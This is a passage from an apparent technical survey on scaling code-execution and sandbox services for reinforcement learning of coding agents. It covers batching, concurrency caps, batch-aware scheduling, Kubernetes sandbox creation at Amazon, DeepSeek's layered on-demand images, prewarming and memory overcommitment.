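| 64 | 32 | 47% | 45 s |
| 8 | 256 | 8% | 13 s |
| 1 | 2,048 | 1% | 7 s |

Halving the time limit to 2 seconds would also cut the time in the first row to about 24 seconds, but it would kill some programs that needed only a little longer to finish.

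The best way to reduce waiting is to send calls in batches but return each result as soon as it is ready, and to let the sender fill free slots with new calls before the rest of the batch finishes. This removes nearly all the waiting and keeps most of the reduction in messages that batching provides.

Microsoft's service can't have spent much time in the modeled state, or its average latency would have been nearer 2 seconds. Either fewer than 1% of calls were slow or most batches were small. Small batches are likely under a light load, when senders often have only a few calls by the end of the fixed wait. But batches fill up during a burst, so this weakness would appear when the service is busiest, and an average over a whole training run could easily hide it.

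### Sending each call as soon as it exists

The trainer can create the same kind of delay before a call reaches the service. In Microsoft's first version, each GPU received a fixed share of the rollouts, and the trainer typically collected all the tool calls of a turn and ran them together. Every rollout on a GPU then had to wait until the longest text in that turn was generated and the slowest program finished. With 16,384 rollouts on 64 GPUs, each GPU has 256. If all 256 make a call and 1% of calls run to the time limit, there is a 92% chance that the whole GPU waits for at least one such call.

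Shang and colleagues replaced this with asynchronous dispatch. The trainer sends each call as soon as the model has written it, and the GPU keeps generating text for other rollouts until the result arrives. Instead of assigning all rollouts at the start, they also began giving each GPU new rollouts only when it has free space in its KV cache, the memory that stores intermediate results for unfinished text. They did this mainly to balance work between GPUs and to avoid discarding half-finished rollouts when the cache overflowed. It probably also helps the execution service by spreading out the calls, since the rollouts start at different times.

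verl's *Reward Loop*, the framework's documentation on computing rewards, recommends asynchronous functions for grading in a sandbox too. An ordinary function blocks its thread until the service replies, so 256 simultaneous requests need 256 threads. An asynchronous function gives up control while it waits, and a single thread can keep all 256 requests open. *RollArt*, a system for training agents on several kinds of hardware, extends the idea to whole rollouts, which generate text, run commands and receive their rewards independently of each other.

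The answer checks that Microsoft moved to the execution service also run asynchronously. At one check per rollout, they add 16,384 runs per step to the 45,000 tool calls, an increase of about a third. The service has room for them. They are less urgent than tool calls, because a rollout can't continue without the result of its tool call, while the trainer doesn't need the result of a check until it selects rollouts for the update. A service with a single first-come, first-served queue can't run tool calls ahead of checks that arrived earlier.

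### Concurrency caps and back-pressure

With asynchronous dispatch, a trainer doesn't wait for replies, so it can open thousands of connections in a second. A service that accepts them all may run out of memory or start more programs than it has cores.

Back-pressure is any mechanism that slows the sending side when the receiving side is full. In Microsoft's design, the senders provide it for the workers by leaving calls beyond the first 2,048 in the queue, but the queue itself can still grow. Judge0, an open-source system for running submitted programs, also limits its queue. By default, it lets up to 100 submissions wait, rejects any more, and starts two workers per processor, so a machine with 64 processors has 128 workers. If a trainer sent 8,192 programs at once to such a machine, Judge0 would accept roughly 228 and reject almost 8,000.

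Rejecting requests when the service is full signals the overload to the trainer immediately. With an unlimited queue, the trainer gets no signal until its requests start to time out, and by then the workers may be running programs whose requests have already expired.

A rejected request has to be retried, usually after a pause. During that pause, newer requests may take the free places, so one rollout's request can be rejected several times in a row. That single request can then delay the whole training step.

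The tool that verl formerly included for SandboxFusion avoided most rejections by limiting requests before they left the trainer. A single counter for the whole cluster held a fixed number of tokens, and each call took one before it was sent and returned it afterwards. Waiting calls received tokens in order, so none could be passed over indefinitely. The counter used separate threads for taking and returning tokens. With a shared thread, a call waiting for a token could block the message returning one, and the system could lock up when all the tokens were in use.

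The counter that limits concurrent requests has to cover the whole cluster because per-process limits add up. If 64 trainer processes each allow 256 concurrent requests, the service may receive 16,384 at once.

It is just as easy to set the cap too low. The default in verl's tool was 10 simultaneous executions. At 0.3 seconds each, this allows 33 calls per second, so 45,000 calls would take 22 minutes. Microsoft's busiest steps averaged slightly more, at 38 calls per second. Ten endless loops would also fill every slot until they reached the default 30-second time limit. The cap of 256 in verl's grading example allows about 850 calls per second, so the same 45,000 calls would take under a minute.

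A reasonable starting point for the cap is the average number of calls in progress, which by Little's law equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time per call. For a burst of 2,000 calls per second at 0.3 seconds each, that gives a cap of about 600. If the machines don't have the cores for 600 programs, a lower cap is better because some rollouts then wait in the queue, where the delay doesn't count against a program's time limit.

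### Code Judge

Code Judge, the open-source service behind rStar2-Agent's tool calls, is small enough for one person to set up in an afternoon. It has three parts:

- A web server accepts programs in Python or C++.
- Redis, a database that stores its data in memory, serves as the queue.
- Workers take programs from the queue, run them and send back the results.

The web interface has two main functions. `run` returns a program's output, which suits tool calls, and `judge` also compares the output with an expected answer, for grading. Both accept many programs in one request. 0xWJ recommends the "long-batch" version of these requests because an ordinary batch may time out before all its programs have finished. A long batch returns its results as one list, so if a trainer waits for the list, one endless loop delays the results of every other program in the batch, as it does with Microsoft's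 senders. Smaller lists reduce this delay in both systems.

The web servers and workers can run on different machines as long as they share one Redis address. In RLinf's guide, the master node runs Redis and 16 web-server processes, and each machine that runs code has 64 workers. To add capacity, users start the same worker script on another machine. If each call takes 0.3 seconds, 64 workers handle about 210 calls per second, so one machine would need about three and a half minutes for 45,000 calls. Keeping 2,048 calls in progress would take 32 such machines. RLinf's example trains a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, so one machine's workers may well be enough for it.

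0xWJ considers a separate group of CPU machines the most flexible arrangement, but the workers can also run on the training servers because they don't need GPUs. If the training machines can't reach each other over HTTP, each can have its own Redis, web server and workers. This is simple, but the machines can't share capacity, so one machine's queue may be full of slow programs while another's workers are idle.

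The shared Redis server can become a bottleneck because it accepts only a limited number of connections. Redis can spread its data over several servers, but 0xWJ warns that Code Judge has had little testing in this mode and may hang or exceed the connection limit. Microsoft's arrangement, with one scheduler for every 1,024 workers, could greatly reduce connections if only the schedulers connect to the master node.

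By default, Code Judge runs programs on the worker's machine without a sandbox. 0xWJ chose this because it works everywhere and is much faster than creating a container for each request. A laboratory that wants to average 0.3 seconds needs the restricted processes or reused containers described earlier, because starting a fresh container takes too long.

### SandboxFusion and ScaleBox

SandboxFusion is simpler to deploy. According to *FullStack Bench*, it needs one Docker image on one server, while the comparable MPLSandbox needs a server plus eight workers for different languages. But a single server eventually runs out of cores, and somebody then has to start copies and divide the requests between them.

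In *ScaleBox*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a service from the Chinese Academy of Sciences that does this automatically. They built it on SandboxFusion and made two main changes to speed it up. A load balancer sends each new request to the next of several machines in turn. Within each machine, ScaleBox runs several programs at once and also runs each program's tests in parallel.

Running a program's tests in parallel helps most near the end of a batch, when few programs are left to run. Suppose a 64-core machine has one program left, with 20 tests of one second each. Running the tests one after another takes 20 seconds and leaves 63 cores idle, while running them all at once takes one second. When every core is already busy, parallel tests gain much less because the total amount of computation stays the same. They can even add computation, because a service that runs tests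 in order can stop at the first failure, but a parallel one has already started the rest.

Zheng and colleagues measured how long it took to check 8,192 Python problems on machines with 64-core Intel Xeon processors. A training step with DAPO's settings also produces 8,192 programs.

| System | Machines | Time | Problems per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SandboxFusion | 1 | 549 s | 14.9 |
| verl's own runner | 1 | 331 s | 24.7 |
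| ScaleBox | 1 | 208 s | 39.3 |
| ScaleBox | 2 | 163 s | 50.1 |
| ScaleBox | 3 | 132 s | 62.1 |

On one machine, ScaleBox was 2.63 times as fast as SandboxFusion. If both did the same work, SandboxFusion must have spent at least 62% of its time on overhead or with cores idle. SandboxFusion was also slower than verl's own runner, so sending code to a separate service doesn't by itself speed up grading. A service speeds up grading when it adds cores or uses them more efficiently.

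Adding machines gave less impressive results: three were only 1.58 times as fast as one. Roughly 100 of the 208 seconds seem not to have shrunk with extra machines. A few very slow problems could cause this, as could work on the machine that sends the requests. Sending requests to each machine in turn may also contribute, because a machine that receives several slow programs still gets its full share of new ones, whereas with a shared queue like Code Judge's it would take fewer.

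ScaleBox's developers ran this comparison themselves, and the result depends on the settings of the other systems. The comparison also covers only one set of problems in one language. Their figure of 39 problems per second can't be compared with the 6,800 calls per second estimated for Microsoft, because each problem here includes all its tests and Microsoft's service had several machines.

### Programs that need a core to themselves

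When the reward depends on speed, running programs on crowded machines can lead to the wrong ones being rewarded. The original tests of the contest problems in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* take only 0.088 seconds on average, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second can change which program looks faster. When the researchers, mostly from Meta, reran unchanged programs on the training machines, the programs' positions against a fixed ranking of human solutions moved by 41 percentile points on average.

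Meta therefore measures speed on a separate CPU cluster that isolates each run from the others. Even there, timings drifted as the state of the service changed. The correlation between rankings based on stored timings and rankings based on fresh ones was only 0.54, but rose to 0.96 after the team corrected for the drift.

*AutoVecCoder* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for training a model to write vectorized code, in which one processor instruction handles several numbers at once. Its service has 64 physical cores and pins each evaluation to one of them. The service first checks that a program's results are correct, with a limit of 20 seconds. If they are, it measures the program's speed three times, with a limit of 150 seconds.

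Reserving a core for each evaluation greatly reduces throughput. If an evaluation takes 10 seconds in total, 64 cores complete 6.4 per second, and a batch of 8,192 takes about 21 minutes. A laboratory can save time by first checking correctness on machines that run many programs at once, then sending only the correct programs to the reserved cores.

### Serving the most urgent batch first

Reserved hardware is expensive, so several training jobs usually share it, and the order of the queue matters. Zhu, Han and colleagues at Peking University and ByteDance studied this problem in *DistRS* (2026). Their example job trains a model to write GPU programs, with 2,048 programs in each step. Compiling a program takes about 50 seconds on CPUs. Running it takes a few seconds and requires a GPU to itself.

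The requests arrived unevenly. They peaked at more than 180 in ten seconds, but for about half of each step there were none, because the model was either updating its weights or still writing its first answers. Requests from the rollouts with the longest text kept arriving long after the peak.

Zhu and colleagues noticed that most of these requests can wait. The programs arrive one at a time, but the trainer can't update the weights until it has the rewards for the whole batch. If rollout *i* finishes at time *r*ᵢ and its program needs *s*ᵢ seconds of grading, the batch can't be complete before

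*T* = the largest value of *r*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ

Suppose the last rollout finishes after 300 seconds and its grading takes 5 seconds, so *T* is 305 seconds. Its grading has to start immediately to avoid delaying training, but a program that arrived at 100 seconds and also needs 5 seconds can start as late as 300 seconds.

Under the Earliest Batch First scheduling rule, a free worker takes a program from the batch with the earliest expected completion time *T*. Programs from the same batch run in order of arrival. The service estimates *T* from the job's previous steps, since arrival patterns change little from one step to the next.

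Suppose two jobs share ten workers, and each program takes one second. Job B submits 100 programs, and job A submits 100 a moment later. All of A's rollouts have finished, so its GPUs are idle, while some of B's rollouts will run for another minute. If the workers run programs in order of arrival, B's finish after 10 seconds and A's after 20. Earliest Batch First runs A's programs first, so A can start its update 10 seconds sooner. B's programs then finish after 20 seconds, which doesn't delay B's update because its last rollouts still need another 40 seconds.

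First-come, first-served scheduling needed 1.5 times as many GPU machines to keep the delay to a few seconds in a test with two overlapping batches that started 100 seconds apart.

The rule decides the order, but the service also needs the right number of workers. DistRS replays the previous step in a simulation to find the fewest workers that would have finished on time. Using past run times alone was risky because nobody can tell in advance which program will loop forever. In the example above, a program with a 60-second limit that starts at second 300 could delay the batch by 55 seconds. DistRS therefore adds workers whenever a queued program would finish too late if it ran to its limit. In a test with a single job, this reduced the average delay from 14.3 to 2.1 seconds and needed only slightly more GPUs.

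With six jobs sharing the service, DistRS used 3.79 times less GPU time than a system that gave each job its own machines and never let anything queue. The added delay averaged 0.62 seconds, in training steps that lasted more than 600 seconds. Most of this saving may come from sharing and queueing rather than the scheduling rule. The six jobs were copies of one recorded job with staggered starts, so the saving could be larger or smaller with a real mixture of jobs.

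The method suits grading much better than tool calls. A delayed tool call postpones the rest of its rollout and can postpone *T*. The delay is harmless only if the rollout would have finished early, which is unknown when the call is made. A service that handles both should normally run tool calls first and grade in the gaps. It should prioritize a batch's grading once that is all the trainer is waiting for.

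*ARL-Tangram* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general scheduler, which Xiaomi uses to train its MiMo models. All jobs send their calls to one central queue, and the scheduler assigns resources to each call separately. It can also give extra cores to a call that would benefit from them, such as a large set of tests. Xiao and colleagues report that calls finished up to 4.3 times faster on average than under existing approaches. In two other jobs, which used web search and scoring models, the number of outside calls varied up to a thousandfold during training, so a fixed allocation for each job would have been idle most of the time.

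Some calls in coding tasks last only a millisecond, so a scheduler that handles every call has little time for each decision. DistRS's simulation takes about 2 seconds for 16,000 requests, which is acceptable because it runs only when a batch starts or finishes. Scheduling short runs individually requires a method as fast as a sorted queue.

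## Starting thousands of long-lived sandboxes at once

A service can reuse containers for short stateless runs but not for software-engineering tasks, where each rollout needs its own repository, packages and running processes for many minutes. For these tasks, the service has to create at least one new sandbox per rollout, and usually another for grading.

These requests come in bursts because many rollouts start together. A DeepSeek job can request its 32,000 sandboxes within a short period, and one platform unit of about 160 machines has created more than 5,000 per second at its peak. In one of Amazon's training campaigns, Yan and colleagues counted an average of 1.8 requests per second, but 132 arrived in one second when two runs started at once. A service that could handle only the average load would need 73 seconds to process those 132 requests.

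Du and colleagues found that sandbox set-up in their own framework takes little of a rollout's time on average, but occasionally takes much longer. These slow cases matter more than the average when a group of rollouts has to wait for the last one to finish.

### One creation request at Amazon

Sandman creates each sandbox as a Kubernetes pod, in six steps:

1. The training job asks the cluster's API server, the program that handles every change to the cluster, for a new pod.
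2. The API server consults admission webhooks, which are small services that check or amend a request before the cluster accepts it.
3. The scheduler chooses a machine with enough free processor cores and memory.
4. The network software on that machine gives the pod an IP address.
5. The machine downloads the task's image, unless it already has a copy, and starts the container.
6. Sandman checks that its daemon inside the sandbox answers, and the rollout can begin.

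Each step has a different bottleneck. Admission webhooks serve every job on the cluster, so one job's burst can block the others. An evaluation at Amazon blocked other jobs this way by sending requests without any limit when the cluster had only one copy of the webhook service, with 384 mebibytes of memory. The team then replaced it with three larger copies. In a later campaign, about 9% of attempts to start a sandbox failed, nearly all because the webhooks were unreachable. Those requests never reached the machines, which may have had plenty of free capacity.

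Placement can fail when people estimate a machine's capacity from the wrong resource. A typical Sandman sandbox reserves 2 virtual processor cores and 8 gibibytes of memory. One type of machine in Amazon's cluster has enough cores for 46 such sandboxes but only enough memory for 21. Nine jobs also got stuck because their settings restricted them to 115 machines that were already full. They finished after the team restarted them with access to the rest of the cluster.

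A machine can run out of IP addresses while the cluster has thousands left. Amazon's network software keeps a small reserve on each machine, and a burst of new pods on a few machines can use up that reserve faster than the software refills it. During one period of about two hours, between 19% and 25% of new pods failed to get an address at the first attempt. They usually got one later, but the slowest 1% took up to 102 seconds to become ready.

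Image downloads are slow even when nothing fails. In Amazon's records of grading sandboxes with images of 1.3 to 8.4 gigabytes, the median creation time was 4.1 seconds if the machine already had the image and 17.4 seconds if it didn't. The time limit has to allow for the download. When the team checked 280 tasks with a 120-second limit that included the download, nine never got a verdict.

A sandbox can also be ready before the trainer can reach it. Sandman originally gave every sandbox a Kubernetes Service, a stable network name that forwards traffic to a pod. The cluster needed time to set up each route, so the first command succeeded a median of 2.3 seconds after the request, even on sandboxes that were already running. With direct IP addresses, it took 0.05 seconds. Kubernetes also describes Services to new containers in environment variables, so with thousands of Services in the cluster,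 each new container received about 23,400 variables.

### Pacing and retries

The simplest protection for these shared services is to send requests more slowly. Sandman does this with a token bucket, a counter that fills at a fixed rate up to a maximum. Each creation request uses one token, and a request that finds the bucket empty has to wait. If the bucket holds *B* tokens and gains *r* per second, the number of requests in any period of *t* seconds is at most

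*B* + *r* × *t*

Suppose the bucket holds 20 tokens and gains 20 per second. Then 20 of the 132 requests in Amazon's burst would go out immediately, and the other 112 over the next 5.6 seconds. This delay is trivial for a 15-minute rollout.

Pacing adds a delay that grows with the number of requests in a burst. At 20 requests per second, a burst of 32,000, which is DeepSeek's scale, would take almost 27 minutes, so pacing can protect a service only if it is already fast enough.

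Some requests will still fail. If a hundred requests fail together and are all retried exactly one second later, they cause the same overload again. Sandman therefore lengthens the delay after each failure and adds a random amount to it. Retries also use tokens, so they can't exceed the rate limit. Sandman retries a request up to 30 times if the API server rejected it because of overload or a webhook timed out.

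Uncontrolled retries can create most of the load. Before building Sandman, its developers used a managed sandbox service from Amazon Web Services that by default allowed 30 calls per second to stop sessions. When many rollouts ended together, stop calls reached about 117 per second, partly because the software tried to stop the same sessions 8 to 13 times.

With pacing in place, the team requested up to 12,000 sandboxes at 20 to 25 per second and had 11,858 running at once. None of the 38,377 creation requests in these tests failed at admission, and the median sandbox was ready 5 to 7 seconds after its request left the queue. The webhook service had also grown by then, the sandboxes were tiny, and most machines already had the 43-megabyte image. The cluster can therefore hold this many sandboxes, but real software tasks would have put much more load on its disks and memory.

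Sandman's rate limit applies to each client separately, so it does not cap the total rate. The comparison described below used 16 client processes, each limited to 20 per second, for a combined limit of 320 per second. Earlier versions of Sandman had lost requests at 100 to 200 per second. A cluster that serves many jobs should have one shared limit.

### Choosing a machine

During a burst of requests, a scheduler can't reliably send each sandbox to the least busy machine because its information is out of date. DeepSeek's scheduler periodically receives a report on how busy every machine is. If 1,000 requests arrived between two reports and each went to the machine that was least busy in the last report, they would all go to the same machine.

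Huang and colleagues avoid this with randomness. For each request, the scheduler excludes machines that are unhealthy or lack the necessary hardware, picks a few of the rest at random, and uses the least busy of those. If it picks 3 of 160 machines, the least busy machine overall has a 3/160 chance of being among them, so it gets about 19 of the 1,000 requests. The busiest machines get almost none, because they are chosen only if the other two machines picked are at least as busy.

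Each copy of the scheduler also adds its own recent placements to the latest report. It has no record of recent placements by other copies, so software on the chosen machine makes a final check and rejects the sandbox if the machine is short of resources. The scheduler then tries another machine. With this check in place, a bad choice only leads to a retry, so the earlier steps can be fast and approximate.

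Reflection applies the same principle to whole clusters. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company creates sandboxes faster than one Kubernetes control system can handle, so it divides them among more than 20 clusters on two clouds. A gateway uses periodic reports of free capacity to pick a cluster, which then accepts or rejects the sandbox.

Sandman asks Kubernetes to spread new sandboxes evenly over the machines. The team compared this with the default scheduler by creating two batches of 1,000 sandboxes at 10 per second:

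| | Default placement | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Machines used | 72 | 375 |
| Most new sandboxes on one machine | 65 | 3 |
| First address assignments that failed | 254 | 0 |
| Slowest 1% ready after | 57 s | 8 s |
| Median wait, including the queue | 61.8 s | 56.2 s |

Spreading removed the long delays but barely changed the median, because a typical request in either batch had already waited 50 seconds for its token. The team ran each batch only once, so changes in the cluster could explain some of the difference.

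Spreading sandboxes across more machines also means more image downloads. The default scheduler used only machines that already had the image, whereas 263 of the 375 machines in the other batch had to download it. This hardly mattered for a 43-megabyte image, but downloading a 6-gigabyte image to 263 machines would transfer about 1.6 terabytes. Reflection instead prefers to run a task where its image already is, unless that cluster or machine is too busy. It has not measured how many downloads this saves. Which policy is better depends on whether addresses or download capacity is scarcer, and a laboratory can avoid much of this tradeoff by reducing the resources needed to load an image.

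### Images built from separate layers

A DeepSeek sandbox contains a base image with the operating system and a programming language, a workspace with the repository and its dependencies, and sometimes toolkits such as the software that runs the coding agent. These parts change at different times. If each task had its own complete image, updating a toolkit would require rebuilding every image that contained it. DeepSeek used 102,171 container workspaces in one week, so one small change could require more than 100,000 rebuilds.

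DeepSeek instead stores the parts separately and combines them when the sandbox starts. It uses overlayfs, a Linux file system that makes a stack of directories, called layers, look like one directory. If two layers contain the same file, the program gets the copy from the higher layer. Each sandbox writes its changes to its own initially empty layer on top, so thousands of sandboxes can share the layers below. Updating a toolkit then means rebuilding one layer. Huang and colleagues needed to add only 30 lines of code to Docker to insert the layers.

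Simpler ways of adding a workspace to a base image work less well. The service could unpack a compressed archive in every sandbox, but this repeats the same work thousands of times during a burst. In DeepSeek's comparison, the same tasks took 79 minutes with archives and 45 minutes with layers, and archives caused about 5.5 times as much writing to disk. The service could also attach a directory from the host, but this hides any files already at that location. If the directory is read-only, programs that write to their own installation folder may fail, as Python does when it tries to cache compiled code.

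*SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) shows that a smaller project can do without container images. It gives each task its own directory and uses Linux namespaces and `chroot`, which makes that directory look like the whole file system. An environment typically takes about 100 megabytes instead of several gigabytes. The system still unpacks archives, but limits how many it unpacks at once to avoid overloading the disk. The tasks share the host's kernel, with the risks described earlier.

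### Reading files only when a program needs them

Layers reduce duplication, but the machine running a sandbox still has to fetch them. DeepSeek's container and microVM images for one week took up more than 130 terabytes, far more than any one machine's disk could hold. Caching helps little, because the median container image was used by only three sandboxes within a job, and these could easily run on three different machines.

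Most of this data is never read. An image contains a complete operating system with compilers, documentation and libraries, while fixing one bug involves a small part of it. Huang and colleagues measured the share that programs read in a sample of images. The last column multiplies it by the image size:

| Language | Image size | Share read | Data read |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 4.9 GB | 8.7% | 0.43 GB |
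| Go | 4.1 GB | 13.3% | 0.55 GB |
| Java | 12.1 GB | 9.2% | 1.1 GB |
| JavaScript | 9.6 GB | 4.2% | 0.40 GB |
| Python | 6.0 GB | 6.0% | 0.36 GB |

DeepSeek starts a container without first downloading its whole image. The machine first downloads only the metadata, which includes the names, sizes and locations of the files. The contents stay in 3FS, a storage system that all the machines share. When a program opens a file, the kernel fetches the part it needs and some neighbouring data. The images use EROFS, a compressed read-only format that lets a program read one part of a file without unpacking the rest. Anything the program writes goes to the machine's own disk, because 3FS is fast for large transfers but slow for many small ones.

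The team tested this by starting 8,192 containers on ten machines for a real evaluation workload with large and varied images. It compared loading on demand with ordinary Docker downloads and with a best case in which every image was already on the machine:

| | Time to finish all tasks | Data written to disk per machine |
|---|---|---|
| Loading on demand | About 35 min | About 700 GB |
| Full download | More than 60 min | More than 1,600 GB |
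| Images already present | About 35 min | About 600 GB |

Loading images on demand was thus about as fast as having them already on the machines. With full downloads, the machines spent much of the first 20 minutes fetching and unpacking images before containers could start. On a busy cluster, the extra disk writes also slow down sandboxes that are already running.

The method moves some of the waiting from the sandbox's startup to its first commands. Reflection, which uses a similar system called Nydus, accepts this because the total amount of data is smaller. A test that opens hundreds of files for the first time may use up part of its time limit waiting for the network. The sandboxes also depend on the shared storage for as long as they run, so a fault there could disrupt all of them at once. DeepSeek's test did not include such a fault.

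Amazon chose not to load images on demand, because that would have required installing extra software on every machine. This is reasonable for its workload, since each training run used only 24 to 88 images. Even 88 images of 8 gigabytes each take up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a large local disk, so most machines will have most of the images after the first few steps. A laboratory with tens of thousands of environments can't rely on its machines already having the images they need.

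On-demand loading also helps when DeepSeek's own machines are more than 80% busy and it sends container tasks to rented ones. Huang and colleagues found that a 30-terabyte set of image files was enough for 70% of their container tasks, so they copied that set to the cloud.

### A burst of 10,000 requests

Yan and colleagues compared Sandman with three open-source systems by sending each 10,000 requests at once. Agent-sandbox and OpenSandbox create Kubernetes pods, as Sandman does, while CubeSandbox restores microVMs from snapshots. The pod-based systems ran one after another on the same 40 machines, and CubeSandbox ran on 42 similar ones. All images were already in place. A sandbox counted as usable once it successfully ran its first command, `true`, which does nothing.

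| System and settings | Usable sandboxes | Half usable after | All usable after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandman, default | 10,000 | 116 s | 308 s |
| Agent-sandbox, default | 1,124 | – | – |
| Agent-sandbox with retries | 6,459 | – | – |
| Agent-sandbox with retries and pacing | 10,000 | 224 s | 576 s |
| Agent-sandbox with retries, pacing and spreading | 10,000 | 198 s | 547 s |
| OpenSandbox with pacing | 5,552 | – | – |
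| CubeSandbox | 7,740 | – | – |
| CubeSandbox, repeating a failed first command | 8,860 | – | – |

In this comparison, how a client sends its requests seems to matter more than which system receives them. The same agent-sandbox software went from 1,124 usable sandboxes to all 10,000 when the Amazon team added retries and pacing on the client's side. Sandman had similar trouble before its final settings, when one configuration without retries delivered only 4,087 of 10,000.

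The speed comparison is much weaker. Sandman finished 44% sooner than the best agent-sandbox configuration in the table, but the team had limited agent-sandbox to about 53 requests per second, while Sandman's limits allowed up to 320. When agent-sandbox ran from a single client process, it delivered all 10,000 sandboxes in 259 to 301 seconds over four runs. Sandman took 237 to 282 seconds in three runs without its network rules, so the ranges overlap. However, Sandman delivered the first half much earlier, in 100 to 104 seconds, compared with 241 to 275 for agent-sandbox.

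Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they spent more effort tuning Sandman, ran most configurations only once, and may not have installed OpenSandbox and CubeSandbox in the best possible way. CubeSandbox's readiness check failed on their machines, so they turned it off, and some sandboxes then received a command before they could run it. In CubeSandbox's most complete run, half of the successful sandboxes were usable within 33 seconds. Someone who knows CubeSandbox well might therefore get much better results from it.

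The systems' start times were even closer with realistic images. The team created 1,024 larger sandboxes on each pod-based system from software-engineering images of about 1.3 gigabytes that the machines had not downloaded before. All three systems delivered every sandbox in 32 to 36 seconds. They differed more in how quickly they ran commands. A command that does nothing took a median of 2 milliseconds on Sandman, 14 on agent-sandbox and 204 on OpenSandbox. Over a rollout with 50 commands, OpenSandbox's delay would add up to about 10 seconds, which is longer than most sandboxes take to start.

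### Starting sandboxes in advance

Prewarming removes the wait by starting sandboxes before anyone asks for them. Sandman can keep a pool of unused sandboxes for each image. When a request arrives, Sandman checks that a waiting sandbox still works, hands it over, and starts a replacement.

Yan and colleagues tested this on grading sandboxes in three pairs of training runs. The pool had a sandbox ready for 93% to 96% of gradings, and the typical wait fell from 6.2 seconds to 0.12. But an unused sandbox reserves its full share of processor and memory and can't serve a task with a different image. The total processor time reserved by a run's sandboxes rose to 2.46 times the original amount.

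Across the three pairs, prewarming added about 1,200 core-hours for roughly 7,250 rollouts. That is about 10 core-minutes per rollout, equivalent to keeping a two-core sandbox idle for five minutes to save six seconds of waiting. The value of that saving depends on whether anything was waiting for the result, and the experiment could not establish that prewarming made training faster. Prewarming is off by default in Sandman.

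The pool kept unused sandboxes for 35 minutes, which was probably too long. When the team replayed the recorded requests with a five-minute limit, the pool still had a sandbox ready at least 94% of the time, and sandboxes sat idle for about half as many hours. About 80% of requests for an image arrive within ten seconds of the previous request for that image, so a sandbox that nobody has requested for several minutes may not be needed again soon.

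A pool that is too small can cause longer waits than having no pool. In another experiment, the team limited the pool to 32 sandboxes and let it start only 0.3 new sandboxes per second. Half of the gradings then had to wait for a new sandbox, typically for 39 seconds. The average wait over all gradings was 20.3 seconds, compared with 7.2 seconds in the runs that created every grading sandbox on demand.

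Grading sandboxes are well suited to prewarming because demand for them is predictable. As soon as a rollout starts, the service can identify which image its grading will need, and it usually has several minutes to prepare the sandbox. Rollout sandboxes are harder to prewarm, since a new batch may need many copies of the same image within a second.

A partial alternative is to prepare only the images. Reflection downloads its most common base images to every machine ahead of time, and the *InfiX-V1* project combines cached images with prewarming when demand rises. Huang and colleagues object that downloading complete images early still transfers the same amount of data and uses the same disk space. They are right about rarely used images, but a base image that hundreds of tasks share is worth keeping on every machine.

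Copying a running sandbox could be as fast as prewarming without requiring a large pool. All the attempts at one task start from the same state, so the service can prepare one sandbox as a template and copy it for the others. With copy-on-write, the copies share the template's data, and only the parts that a copy changes take up new space. DeltaBox, a system by Dong, He and colleagues (2026), uses this approach and can also return a sandbox to an earlier state in an average of 1.86 milliseconds. Copying still requires one template for each task, so it helps most when there are many attempts per task.

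### Removing the central daemon

Docker manages every container on a machine through one background program, the Docker daemon. *NitroBox* attributes much of the delay in creating and resetting containers to this kind of central management, and some to features that reinforcement learning doesn't need, such as support for many unrelated users. Its sandboxes each start, run and reset independently, using Linux namespaces and no administrator rights. Copy-on-write lets several sandboxes share the same starting files.

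In the reported experiments, NitroBox was 10.6 times as fast as Docker at creating a sandbox, 24.6 times as fast at resetting one, and 19.1 times as fast at deleting one. Training a 32-billion-parameter coding model with 32 sandboxes running at a time took 28.4 hours instead of 40.6, and the model passed the same share of tasks.

These speed-ups apply to work on a single machine, which is only a small part of the delay in a large cluster. *Lightweight Linux namespace sandbox with persistent shell and instant reset*, the PyPI page for the nitrobox package, reports that creating a Docker container takes about 320 milliseconds. At Amazon, a missing image added about 13 seconds, and a new sandbox took several seconds even when the image was present. Removing Docker's daemon would not fix an overloaded webhook or a shortage of IP addresses. DeepSeek kept the daemon and still created over 5,000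 sandboxes per second at its peak, or about 31 per second on each machine, although these figures include sandboxes that don't use Docker.

The case is stronger where one machine constantly creates and resets sandboxes, or where a daemon isn't allowed. Shared scientific computing clusters generally forbid Docker's daemon for security reasons and require users to work without administrator rights. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a training system for such clusters that runs each container as an ordinary user process. It gives every container on a machine its own internal address, so two tasks can each start a web server on the same port. Simulated administrator rights inside the container let the model install packages without real privileges on the host.

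## Holding idle sandboxes and removing abandoned ones

A sandbox for a software task is idle most of the time because, after running each command, it waits for the policy model to generate the next one. It must keep its files and processes while it waits. In traces from two of Amazon's training campaigns, Yan and colleagues found that waiting took up 74% to 91% of a sandbox's lifetime. At DeepSeek, Huang and colleagues found that about 90% of sandboxes averaged no more than 5% of the processor capacity requested for them.

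A service can therefore run many more sandboxes than it has cores. But idle sandboxes still occupy memory, and an abandoned one is hard to spot because it looks like one waiting for the model.

### Overcommitting processors and memory

Overcommitting a machine means promising its sandboxes more CPU or memory in total than it has. If 3,200 containers each request one core on a DeepSeek machine with about 190 cores, the service has promised about 17 times as many cores as exist, but at 5% average use the containers need only 160. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine without trouble. Huang and colleagues describe these as densities that have worked, not hard limits.

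Memory is harder to share than processor cores because a core can switch to another sandbox while a program waits, but the memory that the program has filled stays occupied. In *TenonAgent*, Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) recorded a coding agent that reached 469 megabytes during a burst of activity and still held about 150 while it waited. Slowing down such a sandbox doesn't free its memory. DeepSeek's machines have about 1.6 terabytes of memory each, which leaves roughly 490 megabytes for each of 3,200 containers, or 2 gigabytes for each of 800 microVMs.

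If too many sandboxes increase their memory use at once, the kernel starts killing programs. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Firecracker microVMs and 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory. Without memory control, only 20% to 70% of attempts succeeded, and the failed ones had to start again. Reinforcement learning is especially prone to this problem because 16 attempts at one task start together and may run the same memory-intensive tests at about the same time.

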